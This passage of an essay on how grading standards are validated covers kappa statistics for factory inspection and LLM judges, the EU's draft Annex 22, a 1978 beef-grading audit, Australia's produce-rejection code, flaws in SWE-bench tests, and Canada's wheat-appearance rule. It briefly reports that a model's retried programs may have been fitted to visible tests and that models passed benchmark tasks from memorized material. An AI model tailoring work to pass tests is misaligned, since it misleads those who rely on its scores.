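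LEO Pharma's product may contain harmless bubbles, so the staff also looked at saved images to see whether the machine was rejecting faulty containers because of the particle or because of a bubble. This check can expose a machine that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason, which the pass mark alone cannot do. Fifty runs past several cameras had produced about 4,000 image sequences, so the staff used statistical tables by Knapp and Lee Abramson to find out how many runs they needed. With 80 containers in the reject zone and a detection rate of 88% for both people and machine, 12 runs are enough; with 30 containers, 31 runs are needed.

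### Correcting agreement for chance

ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, considers the Knapp method too limited for detailed analysis and presents an alternative, attribute agreement analysis. Several people or machines judge the same items, and the analysis gives misclassification rates for each item and each inspector. A common measure of agreement in such studies is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by chance.

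| | Machine accepts | Machine rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | 85 | 5 |
| **Person rejects** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 items. But each of them accepts 90% of the items, so two graders who accepted at that rate without looking would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and so agree on 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually fill:

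κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value depends on the mix of items. If each grader had rejected half of the items, the same ten disagreements, five each way, would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Like a plain agreement rate, kappa doesn't show which way a machine errs. Suppose the machine instead rejects all ten items that the person rejects, plus ten that the person accepts. They still agree on 90 items. Chance agreement is now 74%, because the machine accepts only 80% of items, and kappa rises to 0.62. If the person is always right, this machine wrongly rejects twice as many items as the first one, despite its higher kappa.

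### Validating LLM judges against people

AI developers usually validate LLM judges in the same way. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared LLM judges with five experts on 135 examples, labelled for memorization, validity and structure. Kappa between the judges and the experts' combined labels was 0.77 for memorization, 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for structure. Kappa between pairs of experts was 0.62–0.88, 0.82–0.91 and 0.74–0.90 respectively, so the judges fell within the human range on all three, though at the bottom of it on validity.

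That comparison slightly favours the judges, because a combined label is usually less erratic than any one person's and so easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* therefore compares judges with a matched human baseline as well as with plain agreement between people. In the scientific-laws study, the judges' kappa with individual experts was 0.66–0.88, still similar to the agreement among experts.

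Other validations from 2026 are less reassuring. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, had two reviewers and an LLM judge apply the same rubrics to 200 criterion-level items. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of the items (kappa 0.82). The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87% (kappa 0.64), and most of its errors were lenient. *BLUEX v2* treats lenient errors as preferable to strict ones in a benchmark that ranks models, but they would be worse in a filter meant to keep out bad items.

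An average can also hide a criterion on which the judge does badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The majority verdict of three judges agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74. But kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether the reply embellished, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help.

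An automated judge has a lower bar to meet when human graders disagree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users contradict them. One expert labelled 320 responses to check the automated judge, and a second labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels. The two experts' overall kappa was only 0.58. On the question of what happened to the disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. The judge agreed with an expert nearly as well as another expert did, but it would be odd to call either set of labels the correct one.

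The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and medical experts across ten studies. But in one study it covers, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority on only 51%.

### The draft European rule for drug factories

In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of drug inspectorates, released a draft rule, *Annex 22*, for consultation. It covers AI models that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity in drug manufacture. Clause 4.3, "No decrease", would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer would have to know how well its current inspectors perform. This is only a minimum standard. If those inspectors were as severe as the ones who rejected 35%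 of acceptable weapons parts, a model could wrongly reject the same share of acceptable products and still meet the standard on false rejections.

The draft also requires more than a comparison with people. Manufacturers would have to verify the labels in their test data to "a very high degree of correctness", for instance through several independent experts or laboratory tests. They would also have to record which features led to an item's rejection and have someone review whether those features were relevant.

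In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example of why features matter. A drug company used an AI tool to classify production incidents by risk, and its quality team approved every classification. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it didn't find words such as "sterile", so it rated every incident low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person approving it, and the reviewers saw the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings from different sites.

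Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The consultation received about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year. The draft bars large language models from critical uses, but that may change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page announces a workshop in June and July 2026 on safeguards that might allow such uses.

### What the 1978 beef audit found

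All of these methods assume that the graders are good. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, published a check on USDA's beef graders. Its expert, Dell Allen of Kansas State University, regraded 2,215 carcasses in 29 plants and concluded that the graders had misgraded 474 of them, or 21%. The USDA supervisors with him agreed with him on 78% of those, and most of the remaining disputes were over tiny differences. The errors that the supervisors accepted still amount to about 17% of the carcasses.

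USDA objected that Allen had more time than its graders and could use instruments. Staats replied that the purpose was to see how well graders did under real working conditions. Speed seems to explain only a small share of the errors. Graders made errors on 24% of carcasses when more than 300 an hour passed them, and on 20% when the carcasses hung still.

The errors also tended to favour the meat packers. Of 497 errors (some carcasses had two), 62% gave the carcass too high a grade. A carcass graded Choice instead of Good, the next grade down, earned the packer about $47 more. The share of errors in the packers' favour varied by region, from 89% at the Amarillo office to 42% in Chicago. One office required about a fifth of a degree less marbling for Choice than another did, which is 20 units on the current scale, or twice the average error that USDA now permits for a camera. A camera trained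 to match the more lenient office would have copied its lower threshold and done well in any test against that office's graders.

Defenders of the trained-grader view can answer that the audit relied on an expert grader, and that it shows only that the best graders, working under good conditions, should set the standard. USDA's panel of three experts in bright light is a fair attempt at this. But in 1978, senior graders had missed the problem too. National supervisors visited the six offices 36 times in a year and reported minor differences three times, none involving the two offices that Allen found furthest apart.

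### When more than one answer is defensible

Some disagreement between graders isn't error. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied "rating indeterminacy", where an item has several defensible ratings because the item or the criteria are ambiguous, or because people disagree on principle. Most validation studies make each rater choose one answer and treat the most popular choice as correct.

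Suppose ten people rate a comment. Three think only "toxic" is defensible, three think only "not toxic" is, and four think both are. If those four choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one, the vote is seven to three for "not toxic". An automated judge that identifies both readings but picks "toxic" when forced is then scored as wrong, while a cruder judge that misses the toxic reading is scored as right. If the raters could have marked every defensible answer, each label would have received seven marks, and the first judge would have done well.

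Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters pick only one answer, their choices cannot in general reveal which answers they find defensible, even if they never make mistakes. The choices can reveal this only if each combination of defensible answers has its own option, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues also prove that two measures of a judge's performance can rank judges in opposite orders unless one measure always rises with the other.

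Guerdan and colleagues then tried this on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so nobody knows how many of the people in that category would also have accepted "toxic". They recalculated the results under different assumptions. If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same keep-or-remove decision as the human raters on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would have, Sonnet's figure was 55% and Mistral Small's was 84%. Choosing the judge that agreed most with the majority vote led to Sonnet in both cases, though in the second it was 34% worse than the best available judge. Both models are old and the 30% is an assumption, but the company could not have worked out which judge to buy from the ratings alone.

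### What panels can and cannot correct

People usually respond to such problems by collecting more ratings, which reduces random error. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, keep-or-remove decisions based on one rating per item differed from the whole population's decision for 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. In beef grading, if each expert's marbling scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 30 units, averaging three experts' scores reduces it to about 17, and averaging nine reduces it to 10.

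As with factory inspectors, collecting more ratings does not correct an error that the graders share. USDA picks its team of experts each year at sessions where graders compare and align their scores, so the experts may well share whatever habits those sessions teach. The same three experts score both the calibration and the test carcasses, so a camera can learn their shared error from the first set and score well by repeating it on the second.

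A panel also cannot settle an ambiguous criterion by voting. A larger vote gives a more precise estimate of how people choose when they have to, which is useful, but the four raters who found both answers defensible still find both defensible. If the graders lack information, such as how tender the beef will be, adding more graders will not supply it.

Finally, as the St George's program showed, close agreement with graders does not mean their unwritten criteria are good. METR's maintainers at least had to give a reason for each rejection. A project can dispute a reason such as "ignores our conventions", or publish the conventions so that the next contributor can follow them.

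## The view that the written specification sets the standard

On this view, a grader may reject an item only if it fails a requirement that the organisation has stated. The argument is that suppliers cannot reasonably be expected to meet requirements they don't know about. Suppose a supermarket tells growers it wants cucumbers between 15 and 20 centimetres long. Growers can sort their cucumbers by length before loading the truck. But if the supermarket's inspector also rejects curved cucumbers and nobody has told the growers, they will keep sending curved ones and paying to take them back.

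A stated requirement also lets other people check a rejection. If an inspector rejects a cucumber for being 22 centimetres long, anyone with a ruler can check. If the inspector rejects it for "poor quality", which the specification doesn't define, the grower can only ask another inspector, and nothing settles the matter if the inspectors disagree. An auditor can look for the requirement behind each rejection. On this view, a rejection with no such requirement is an error, even if every trained grader agrees with it. The St George's program would have failed that check, since the school can hardly have told applicants that women and people with non-European names would score lower.

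### Rejecting fresh produce

Growers have little time to dispute a rejection because the rejected produce is their evidence, and it spoils. In September 2024, midway through an inquiry into supermarkets, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) reported that suppliers of perishable products had strong concerns about how supermarkets applied their quality standards. The suppliers also complained about demand forecasts and about weekly tenders that lacked transparency.

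The number of formal complaints is probably a poor guide to the number of bad rejections. AUSVEG, which represents vegetable growers, told the inquiry that growers feared commercial retribution if they raised an issue with a retailer or used the complaints mechanisms. The ACCC, which published its final report in March 2025, found a significant imbalance of bargaining power between supermarkets and fresh produce suppliers. Complaints like these don't provide an error rate like the one Dell Allen's regrading produced for beef. Measuring one would require someone to re-examine rejected loads before they rotted.

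A mandatory Food and Grocery Code took effect on 1 April 2025. According to AFGC's *An Overview of FGCC 2025* (2025), an industry guide, it applies to grocery businesses with annual turnover above $5 billion, currently Aldi, Coles, Metcash and Woolworths. The same four companies had signed an earlier, voluntary code. A 2024 review judged that code ineffective, partly because companies could choose whether to join and faced no civil penalties for breaking it, according to the *Explanatory Statement* (2024) in the Federal Register of Legislation.

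The fresh produce section of the *Competition and Consumer (Industry Codes—Food and Grocery) Regulations 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) nearly makes the written-specification view law. A supermarket must give suppliers its quality specifications in "clear, unambiguous and concise written terms". It may reject produce only if the produce fails those specifications, the supermarket has not already accepted it, and the rejection comes within 24 hours of delivery. According to the ACCC's guidance, all three conditions must hold. The supermarket must then give the supplier written reasons within 48 hours. Breaking these rules can lead to civil penalties.

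Other parts of the code apply the same idea to larger decisions. Before a supermarket reviews which products it stocks, it must tell the suppliers who might lose out its key criteria. It may drop a product only for genuine commercial reasons that it can prove. It may not retaliate against suppliers and must have written procedures for checking that its buyers' decisions are not retaliation. These protections only help suppliers who know about them, and in June 2026 FoodProcessing's *Know Your Grocery Code program for fresh food suppliers to supermarkets* described a government-funded course on the subject.

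A written reason for rejection is only as useful as the specification behind it. Suppose the specification allows apples with "slight blemishes", and the supermarket rejects a load because the blemishes are more than slight. The supermarket has cited a stated requirement, but its inspector still decided how much is slight, and might decide differently in a week when the supermarket has ordered too many apples. A limit of two square centimetres of scarring, on no more than 5% of the apples, would leave the inspector much less discretion, because two people measuring the same sample should get nearly the same answer.

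The code also requires specifications to be reasonable, which depends partly on whether the supermarket gives the same ones to every supplier of that kind of produce. This prevents a buyer from writing a harsher specification for one grower, but an inspector could still interpret the same specification more harshly for that grower, and only a comparison of actual rejections would reveal it.

### How SWE-bench grades a program

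Coding tests offer more exact evidence on unstated requirements, because anyone can rerun them on the same program. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a problem reported to one of 12 open-source Python projects and later fixed by the project. The contributor who fixed it usually had to show that the fix worked, so they also wrote tests. SWE-bench reuses those tests to grade fixes by AI agents.

In SWE-bench, the agent receives the problem report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. When the agent finishes, SWE-bench runs two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and passed after the project's own fix, so it should show whether the agent has solved the problem. The second set passed both before and after that fix, so it should show whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

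This view works well when the report contains everything needed to pass the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a report that a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test gives the function the same expression and checks the result. Reviewers gave both the report and the test the best possible mark.

In another task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that the library ignored an option called "copy" and asked whether this was intended. An agent could make the option work, remove it, or warn people that it had no effect. The project chose to warn people, and the test checks the warning's exact wording, including the number of the version that would remove the option. Contributors had settled on that wording in a discussion the agent couldn't read, so an agent would have almost no chance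 of passing.

OpenAI hired 93 developers to look for such problems in 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task and rated its faults from 0 to 3, and OpenAI discarded the task if any reviewer rated a fault 2 or 3. Under this rule, 61.1% of tasks had tests that might fail valid solutions, and 38.3% had descriptions that were too vague. Including other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of tasks. It acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict. For example, if each reviewer had independently objected to the tests of 27% of tasks, at least one reviewer would have objected to about 61% of them.

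The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading model, had scored at most 16% on the original benchmark and reached 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI also found that scores rose within each group of similarly difficult tasks, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### OpenAI's 2026 audit

Eighteen months later, OpenAI found in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many bad tests had survived the screening. For this study, at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

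| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other material flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material flaw | 59.4% | 82 |

Overspecified tests require something the task description does not specify. Narrow tests are overspecified because they accept only one way of writing the program when others would also work, and wide tests because they check for functions the description never mentions.

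The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. It concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complained that pyreverse's diagram of a class did not show the type given in a type hint, a note in the code that a value should be text. The project's own fix added a function called get_annotation. The test file imports that function by name in its opening lines, although the name appears nowhere in the task description.

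An agent might put the same logic in a function with a different name, or in no separate function at all. Python then stops with an error at the import line and runs none of the tests in that file, so a fix that draws exactly the diagram the user wanted gets the same result as no fix.

The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. Its function, nthroot_mod, takes numbers a, n and p and looks for every x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the task description, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, if a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17, both a and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0, so 0 belongs in the answer. A programmer could fix this with one extra check.

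But the project had fixed three reported problems at once, and its fix also made the function work when p is not a prime number. SWE-bench took the description from one of the three reports and the tests from all three. OpenAI saw models correctly make the described fix and then fail because they had not made the other two.

Adding the other two reports to the SymPy description would make its tests fair. For the pylint task, it would be better to rewrite the tests so that they check only the diagram. Adding "name your function get_annotation" to the description would also make those tests passable, but the user never cared about the name.

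### What the 59.4% measures

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, so they are not a random sample of the benchmark. Models tend to fail tasks with bad tests as well as tasks that are simply hard, so this selection would include both. If the engineers were right that 82 of the tasks are flawed, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are.

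The tests for the other 362 tasks may still be unsound, because the model's success shows only that they can be passed. If a test requires an unstated function name and the model happens to choose it, the task looks fair.

METR's small check of failed fixes rarely found a valid one, but this need not contradict OpenAI's result. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject a correct fix, and an agent can write a bad fix for a task that also has such a test.

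Three reviewers checked each task and any one of them could veto it, yet 82 flawed tasks got through. This is probably because a reviewer reading a test has to imagine correct solutions that it would reject, with the project's own solution already in view. Failed attempts supply real alternatives, so an organisation looking for unstated requirements in its own grader could start with the cases where capable people or systems keep failing.

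Some models solved tasks whose tests should have been almost impossible to pass, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew the parameter from a later version of Django, a popular web framework. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks, which means they had been trained on that material.

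An unstated requirement gives an advantage to anyone with inside information. A grower with a friend in the supermarket's buying office would learn of the unstated rule about curved cucumbers, and the supermarket might conclude that this grower was simply better. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after concluding that they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen.

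### Hidden cases and hidden requirements

This view still allows secret tests. A school can publish its syllabus and keep the exam questions secret, and few students would call that unfair. Coding tests can likewise hide their test cases, as long as they disclose the requirements.

Hiding the cases prevents people from fitting their work to them instead of to the task. In the extreme, a program could store the right answer to every published case and be useless for anything else. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested models on *CodeAssay*, a benchmark of 185 Python tasks. They showed the models about half of each task's tests and let a model that failed any of those try once more. GPT-4o-mini's second try turned four failures on the hidden tests into passes, but three passes into failures. The researchers suspect that some of the new programs fitted the visible tests too closely.

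An auditor can tell a hidden case from a hidden requirement by asking whether a competent person could work out the expected result from the description alone, for example from "return the average of a list of numbers".

| Hidden test | Expected result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2, 4 and 9 | 5 | A case |
| Average of −3 and 3 | 0 | A case |
| Average of 1, 1 and 2 | 1.33 exactly | A requirement to round to two decimals |
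| Average of an empty list | 0 | A requirement to return 0 and not an error |

Cases like the last row cause arguments. A careful programmer should notice that a list might be empty, so it is fair to test whether the program handles that case. But the description doesn't specify what the program should return then, so a test that accepts only 0 penalises people who made another sensible choice.

Siddeeq and colleagues applied this rule to their own benchmark. One of them audited tasks that others had written, looking for mistakes in the model solutions, tests of anything the description did not state, and wrong programs that would pass. In the records for the first 138 tasks (by coincidence, the same number as in OpenAI's audit), 28 tasks, or about a fifth, had tests that required unstated behaviour. The researchers had written these tests specifically to grade other people's programs, unlike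 SWE-bench's tests, whose faults might be excused because they were written for another purpose.

The opposite fault was more common. In 59 tasks, the auditor could produce a wrong program that passed. Siddeeq and colleagues dropped three tasks and repaired the rest by changing the description or the tests.

They then graded 1,890 stored programs, 14 for each of 135 tasks, with both the old tests and the repaired ones. The verdict changed for 170 programs, or 9.0%. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, because the two kinds of error almost cancelled out. But the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, so the old tests had made the models look more alike than they were.

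The models had written these programs from the repaired descriptions. A program might fail an old test just because it followed a new instruction, so the 87 may overstate how many good programs the old benchmark would have rejected.

Even after the repairs, the tests did not check everything in the descriptions. Siddeeq and colleagues planted small faults in their own model solutions, producing 4,008 faulty versions, and the hidden tests caught 74.8% of them. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some of the planted changes could have been harmless. Two tasks require code that works safely when several threads (strands of work within one program) use it at once, and ordinary tests of a program's output cannot confirm that in standard Python. A specification can therefore include requirements that the grader cannot enforce, and an audit that examines only rejections would miss them.

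### Requirements that nobody writes down

The obvious objection to this view is that no specification states every requirement. A specification for lettuces, for example, does not need to say that they should not arrive frozen. SWE-bench also relies on an unstated requirement, and nobody minds. Its second set of tests checks that a fix has not broken the rest of the project, though users who report bugs rarely ask for this.

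Laws have gaps too. The Food and Grocery Code gives a supermarket 48 hours to send written reasons for rejecting a load but does not specify when the 48 hours begin. If a load arrives at 6 a.m. on Monday and the supermarket rejects it at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, the deadline could be 6 a.m. on Wednesday or 5 a.m. on Thursday. Most readers would probably count from the rejection, but they would be relying on common sense.

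Adding text to a specification helps only up to a point. Under the code, specifications should be both unambiguous and concise, but these aims conflict. A specification that covered every possible defect in a tomato would be too long for most growers to read, so some of its requirements would in effect be unstated. CodeAssay can require the description alone to be enough because its tasks are small, with model solutions averaging about 20 lines. In a project with hundreds of thousands of lines, many of the constraints on a fix are in the existing source code.

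A defender of the written specification can reply that a requirement counts as stated if an informed reader could infer it from the text and the other material they had. This is sensible, but it complicates the view because somebody now has to decide what an informed reader could infer.

### Where reviewers draw the line

OpenAI's reviewers in 2024 tolerated small gaps in task descriptions. Tasks rated 1 stayed in because a minor fault was not considered unfair, and only those rated 2 or 3 were removed. The scale allowed for omissions, which nearly every description has, unless they could make a sound solution fail.

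Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) offer a more explicit rule in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. Their requirements are whatever a maintainer who knows the project would set for the task. For example, a fix that changes the inputs a function expects must also update the places that call the function, even though no bug report would mention this. They exclude any criterion that would reject a correct solution merely for taking a different approach.

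The rule sorts the examples fairly well. None of the following requirements appears in the task description.

| Unstated requirement | Could an informed programmer foresee it? |
|---|---|
| Keep the project's other functions working | Yes |
| Update every call to a function whose inputs have changed | Yes |
| Follow conventions that are visible in the surrounding code | Usually |
| Follow conventions that only the maintainers know | No |
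| Name a new function get_annotation | No |
| Match the exact wording of a new warning | No |
| Fix two other problems from separate reports | No |

Rejections based on unwritten project conventions are hard to judge. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some working fixes for ignoring such conventions, and whether that was fair depends on whether the agent could have learned them from the code. Maintainers may also apply conventions unpredictably, since those in the study rejected many human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted.

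Gerek and colleagues handle such cases by weighting the criteria. An AI agent studies the project and lists criteria worth 1, 2 or 3 points each, and a model then marks a fix against them. Minor extras, such as an entry in the project's list of changes, can be worth only 1 point. If a task has criteria worth 3, 3, 2 and 1, a fix that misses only the last scores 8 out of 9. Missing a convention can therefore lower the score without determining whether the fix is accepted. An organisation that has to accept or reject submissions still needs a cut-off and should tell people what it is.

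The agent that writes the list sees how many lines the project's own fix changed, but not the fix itself. This is useful because a person who has seen one solution easily mistakes its details for requirements. Even so, among fixes that passed the tests, those resembling the project's own scored higher, and the difference was greatest on criteria about which parts of the code to change. Some of those fixes may really have been better, but Gerek and colleagues think this pattern suggests that their criteria still favour one approach.

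Gerek and colleagues checked their scores against SWE-bench Verified's tests, using 7,291 fixes by fifteen systems. When one fix passed and another failed on the same task, the passing fix had the higher score about 83% of the time. This is reasonable agreement, but the tests include the ones OpenAI found faulty, and Gerek and colleagues traced some of the disagreements to tests that did not match the task.

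Asking what an experienced maintainer would require means relying on the trained grader again, but only for the narrower question of what someone outside the project could have known. An organisation could put that question to several knowledgeable people who have not seen its grader's decisions. If none of them lists a requirement that the grader enforces, suppliers probably couldn't have guessed it either.

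After an unstated requirement is found, someone still has to decide whether to write it down or drop it. If customers won't buy curved cucumbers, the supermarket should add a limit on curvature to its specification and give growers time to adjust. The inspector should stop rejecting curved cucumbers if nobody can explain what is wrong with them.

A written requirement can also be a bad one. A supermarket could publish an exact colour chart for tomatoes, apply it identically to every grower and explain each rejection on time, and still reject tomatoes that taste as good and keep as long as the ones it accepts. The code's demand that specifications be reasonable is meant to deal with that, but reading the colour chart can't show whether it is reasonable, so someone has to check how the rejected tomatoes taste and how long they keep.

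## The view that results set the standard

On this view, a grade is right when it predicts what the buyer or user will get. A baker pays more for a better class of wheat because it should make better bread, and a shopper pays more for a better grade of beef because it should make a better meal. If the grade doesn't predict the quality of the bread or the meal, it hardly matters how consistently graders apply it or how clearly it is defined. Graders' habits and written specifications both began as guesses about what would turn out well, and results can show whether those guesses were right.

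Results can also settle arguments that the other two views leave open. If two experts disagree about a carcass, someone can cook and taste the meat. If a supplier says a written requirement is pointless, someone can mill wheat that fails it and bake a loaf. Western Canada long had a wheat rule that was public and applied by trained inspectors, so it satisfied both of the other views fairly well, but it also stopped breeders from finding out how some promising wheats would bake.

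### How Canadian inspectors sorted wheat by eye

For more than 80 years, the grain trade in western Canada told classes of wheat apart by looking at the kernels. *Threatened Harvest* (Sinclair and Grieshaber-Otto, 2009) describes the eight milling classes. Red Spring wheat, used for bread, has small to medium kernels of a translucent red. Amber Durum, used for pasta, has longer amber kernels with angular sides. At the elevator, where farmers deliver their grain for storage, the operator could see which bin a truckload belonged in. Inspectors could spot one class mixed into another, and a foreign buyer could check a shipment by picking up a handful.

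Kernel appearance predicted baking quality because government registration rules required the two to match, not because color itself makes wheat good for bread. Farmers could sell only registered varieties as milling wheat. To join a class, a new variety had to perform like that class in quality tests and also look like it. The second requirement was called kernel visual distinguishability (KVD). Because registration excluded any variety whose looks didn't match its quality, inspectors could rely on appearance.

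Inspectors could not rely completely on appearance, because an unregistered wheat variety might look just like Red Spring but bake badly. The Canadian Grain Commission, which regulated grain quality, was already using protein and DNA tests for such cases in 2005, according to its *Quality Matters*.

### How the rule kept out wheat for its looks

A variety that looked like Red Spring but baked differently could not be registered in any class, even if farmers only wanted it for animal feed, because some of it would have ended up in shipments of bread wheat. A variety with the same baking quality as Red Spring was also unacceptable if it looked different, because inspectors would have mistaken its kernels for contamination.

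Julian Thomas, a wheat breeder at a government research centre, argued against KVD in an appendix to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Agriculture and Agri-Food's *Report on the Review of the Canada Grain Act* (2006). Three breeding lines were highly resistant to fusarium head blight, a fungal disease, but officials refused to test their quality because they looked wrong. One of them, BW330, had almost entirely Red Spring ancestry, both its parents met KVD, and its appearance had been checked before it went to the inspectors. If any of the three would have made good bread, excluding it was a false rejection, but nobody could know without a quality test.

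The rule also worked against high yields, because wheat that yields more tends to have bigger kernels. Thomas looked at 341 varieties from one series of trials. Of the 31 that yielded over 10% more than the standard variety, 29 also had larger kernels, most of them much larger.

Breeders doubted that inspectors could apply the rule reliably. Brian Fowler, who bred winter wheat at the University of Saskatchewan, told the committee in October 2006 that breeders had planted registered Red Spring varieties in trials as hidden checks, and that inspectors found their appearance unacceptable about 10% of the time (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #17 for Agriculture and Agri-Food in the 39th Parliament*). He said inspectors had also rejected nine winter wheats as apparent mixtures of winter and spring kernels, although the parents of all nine were registered varieties with an acceptable appearance.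 Thomas added that the envelopes sent to inspectors had the variety's name on the outside, so inspectors normally knew the expected answer before looking.

Fowler reasoned that if elevators had sorted wheat by eye, about 10% of farmers' Red Spring deliveries should have failed as well. They didn't, so Fowler concluded that the elevators simply asked farmers what they had brought. Fowler later called KVD "a placebo that worked because everyone believed it worked" in *Winter Wheat Production in Western Canada*. The hidden checks are good evidence that the rule was unreliable in breeding trials, but weaker evidence about elevators, which may have looked at the same kernels less strictly.

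### What the rule cost

The committee's report gives several estimates, in Canadian dollars, of what KVD cost wheat growers. A 2003 study by Brian Oleson put the gain from ending it at over $100 million a year, once breeders had five to ten years to respond. Another estimate was about $200 million, most of it from an assumed 5% rise in yields.

Thomas arrived at $420 million by comparing spring wheat with durum, which looks different from other wheat anyway, so KVD hardly constrained its breeders. Durum yields had risen by 0.81% a year, against 0.31% for spring wheat. Over 30 years, that gap of half a percentage point adds up to 15%, and 15% of a crop of 14 million tonnes at $200 a tonne is $420 million. The estimate assumes that KVD caused the whole gap. But Canadian durum breeding was also just getting started, as Thomas acknowledged, and a young programme may make faster progress.

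Thomas also pointed out that Oleson's estimate of a 5% yield loss was little more than a guess. Still, a loss that size would have cost $7 to $12 a tonne, while the likely replacement, signed declarations and laboratory tests, would have cost $1.50 to $3.75. KVD looked free because nobody received a bill for it. Its defenders could reply that declarations might be worse at preventing mix-ups, and this comparison leaves out the cost of mix-ups.

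### The end of KVD

Others besides breeders wanted the rule to go. The Pig Site's *Revitalization of Wheat Research Expected* (2008) reported that pig farmers wanted high-yielding feed wheat to compete with American corn. Ethanol producers wanted cheap starch, and the US government also objected to KVD. Conrad Johnson, a farmer who chaired a small railway, told the 2006 hearing that American buyers "don't care what it looks like" and "want to know what it does." He said they first asked for a falling number test, which detects damage from sprouting.

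In June 2006 the Grain Commission proposed a compromise that would keep KVD for Red Spring and durum, which covered most of the wheat acreage, and drop it for the minor classes. That November the committee, chaired by Gerry Ritz, recommended abandoning KVD entirely. Ritz later became agriculture minister and announced in February 2008 that KVD would end for every class on 1 August. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2008) also removed it from the rules for imported seed.

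A declaration system replaced it. Officials described the system at a 2008 hearing, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #33 for Agriculture and Agri-Food in the 39th Parliament*. Farmers would sign a form once a year at each elevator they used, stating that their wheat was eligible for the class they wanted to be paid for. Grain companies would make similar declarations later in the chain, and the Commission would test samples from railcars and ships. Laboratories could identify varieties, but elevators did not yet have a cheap test they could run while the truck waited. The Canadian Wheat Board, the monopoly seller of western wheat, would have preferred to wait until 2010.

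In the Manitoba Co-operator's *High-Yielding Wheat Remains Elusive* (2009), Earl Geddes of the Wheat Board complained about heavy spending on testing and the risk to Canada's reputation for quality, and noted that the promised high-yielding wheats had not arrived. The newspaper reported that none of the five lines recommended that year for a new general purpose class beat the standard varieties, but it also listed a winter wheat that yielded 10% more than an established one.

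John Duvenaud, a grain market newsletter editor, argued in the Manitoba Co-operator's *Killing KVD undermines “branding” of western Canadian wheat* (2009) that buyers could no longer recognise Canadian wheat by sight, and that farmers were signing up to an unknown legal liability. Sinclair and Grieshaber-Otto, whose study had funding from a public service union, gave the example of a trucker who loads wheat from the wrong bin, after which the farmer who signed the declaration could have to pay for a contaminated bin at the elevator. Officials had said that farmers could limit this risk by knowing what they grew and keeping a sample of each delivery.

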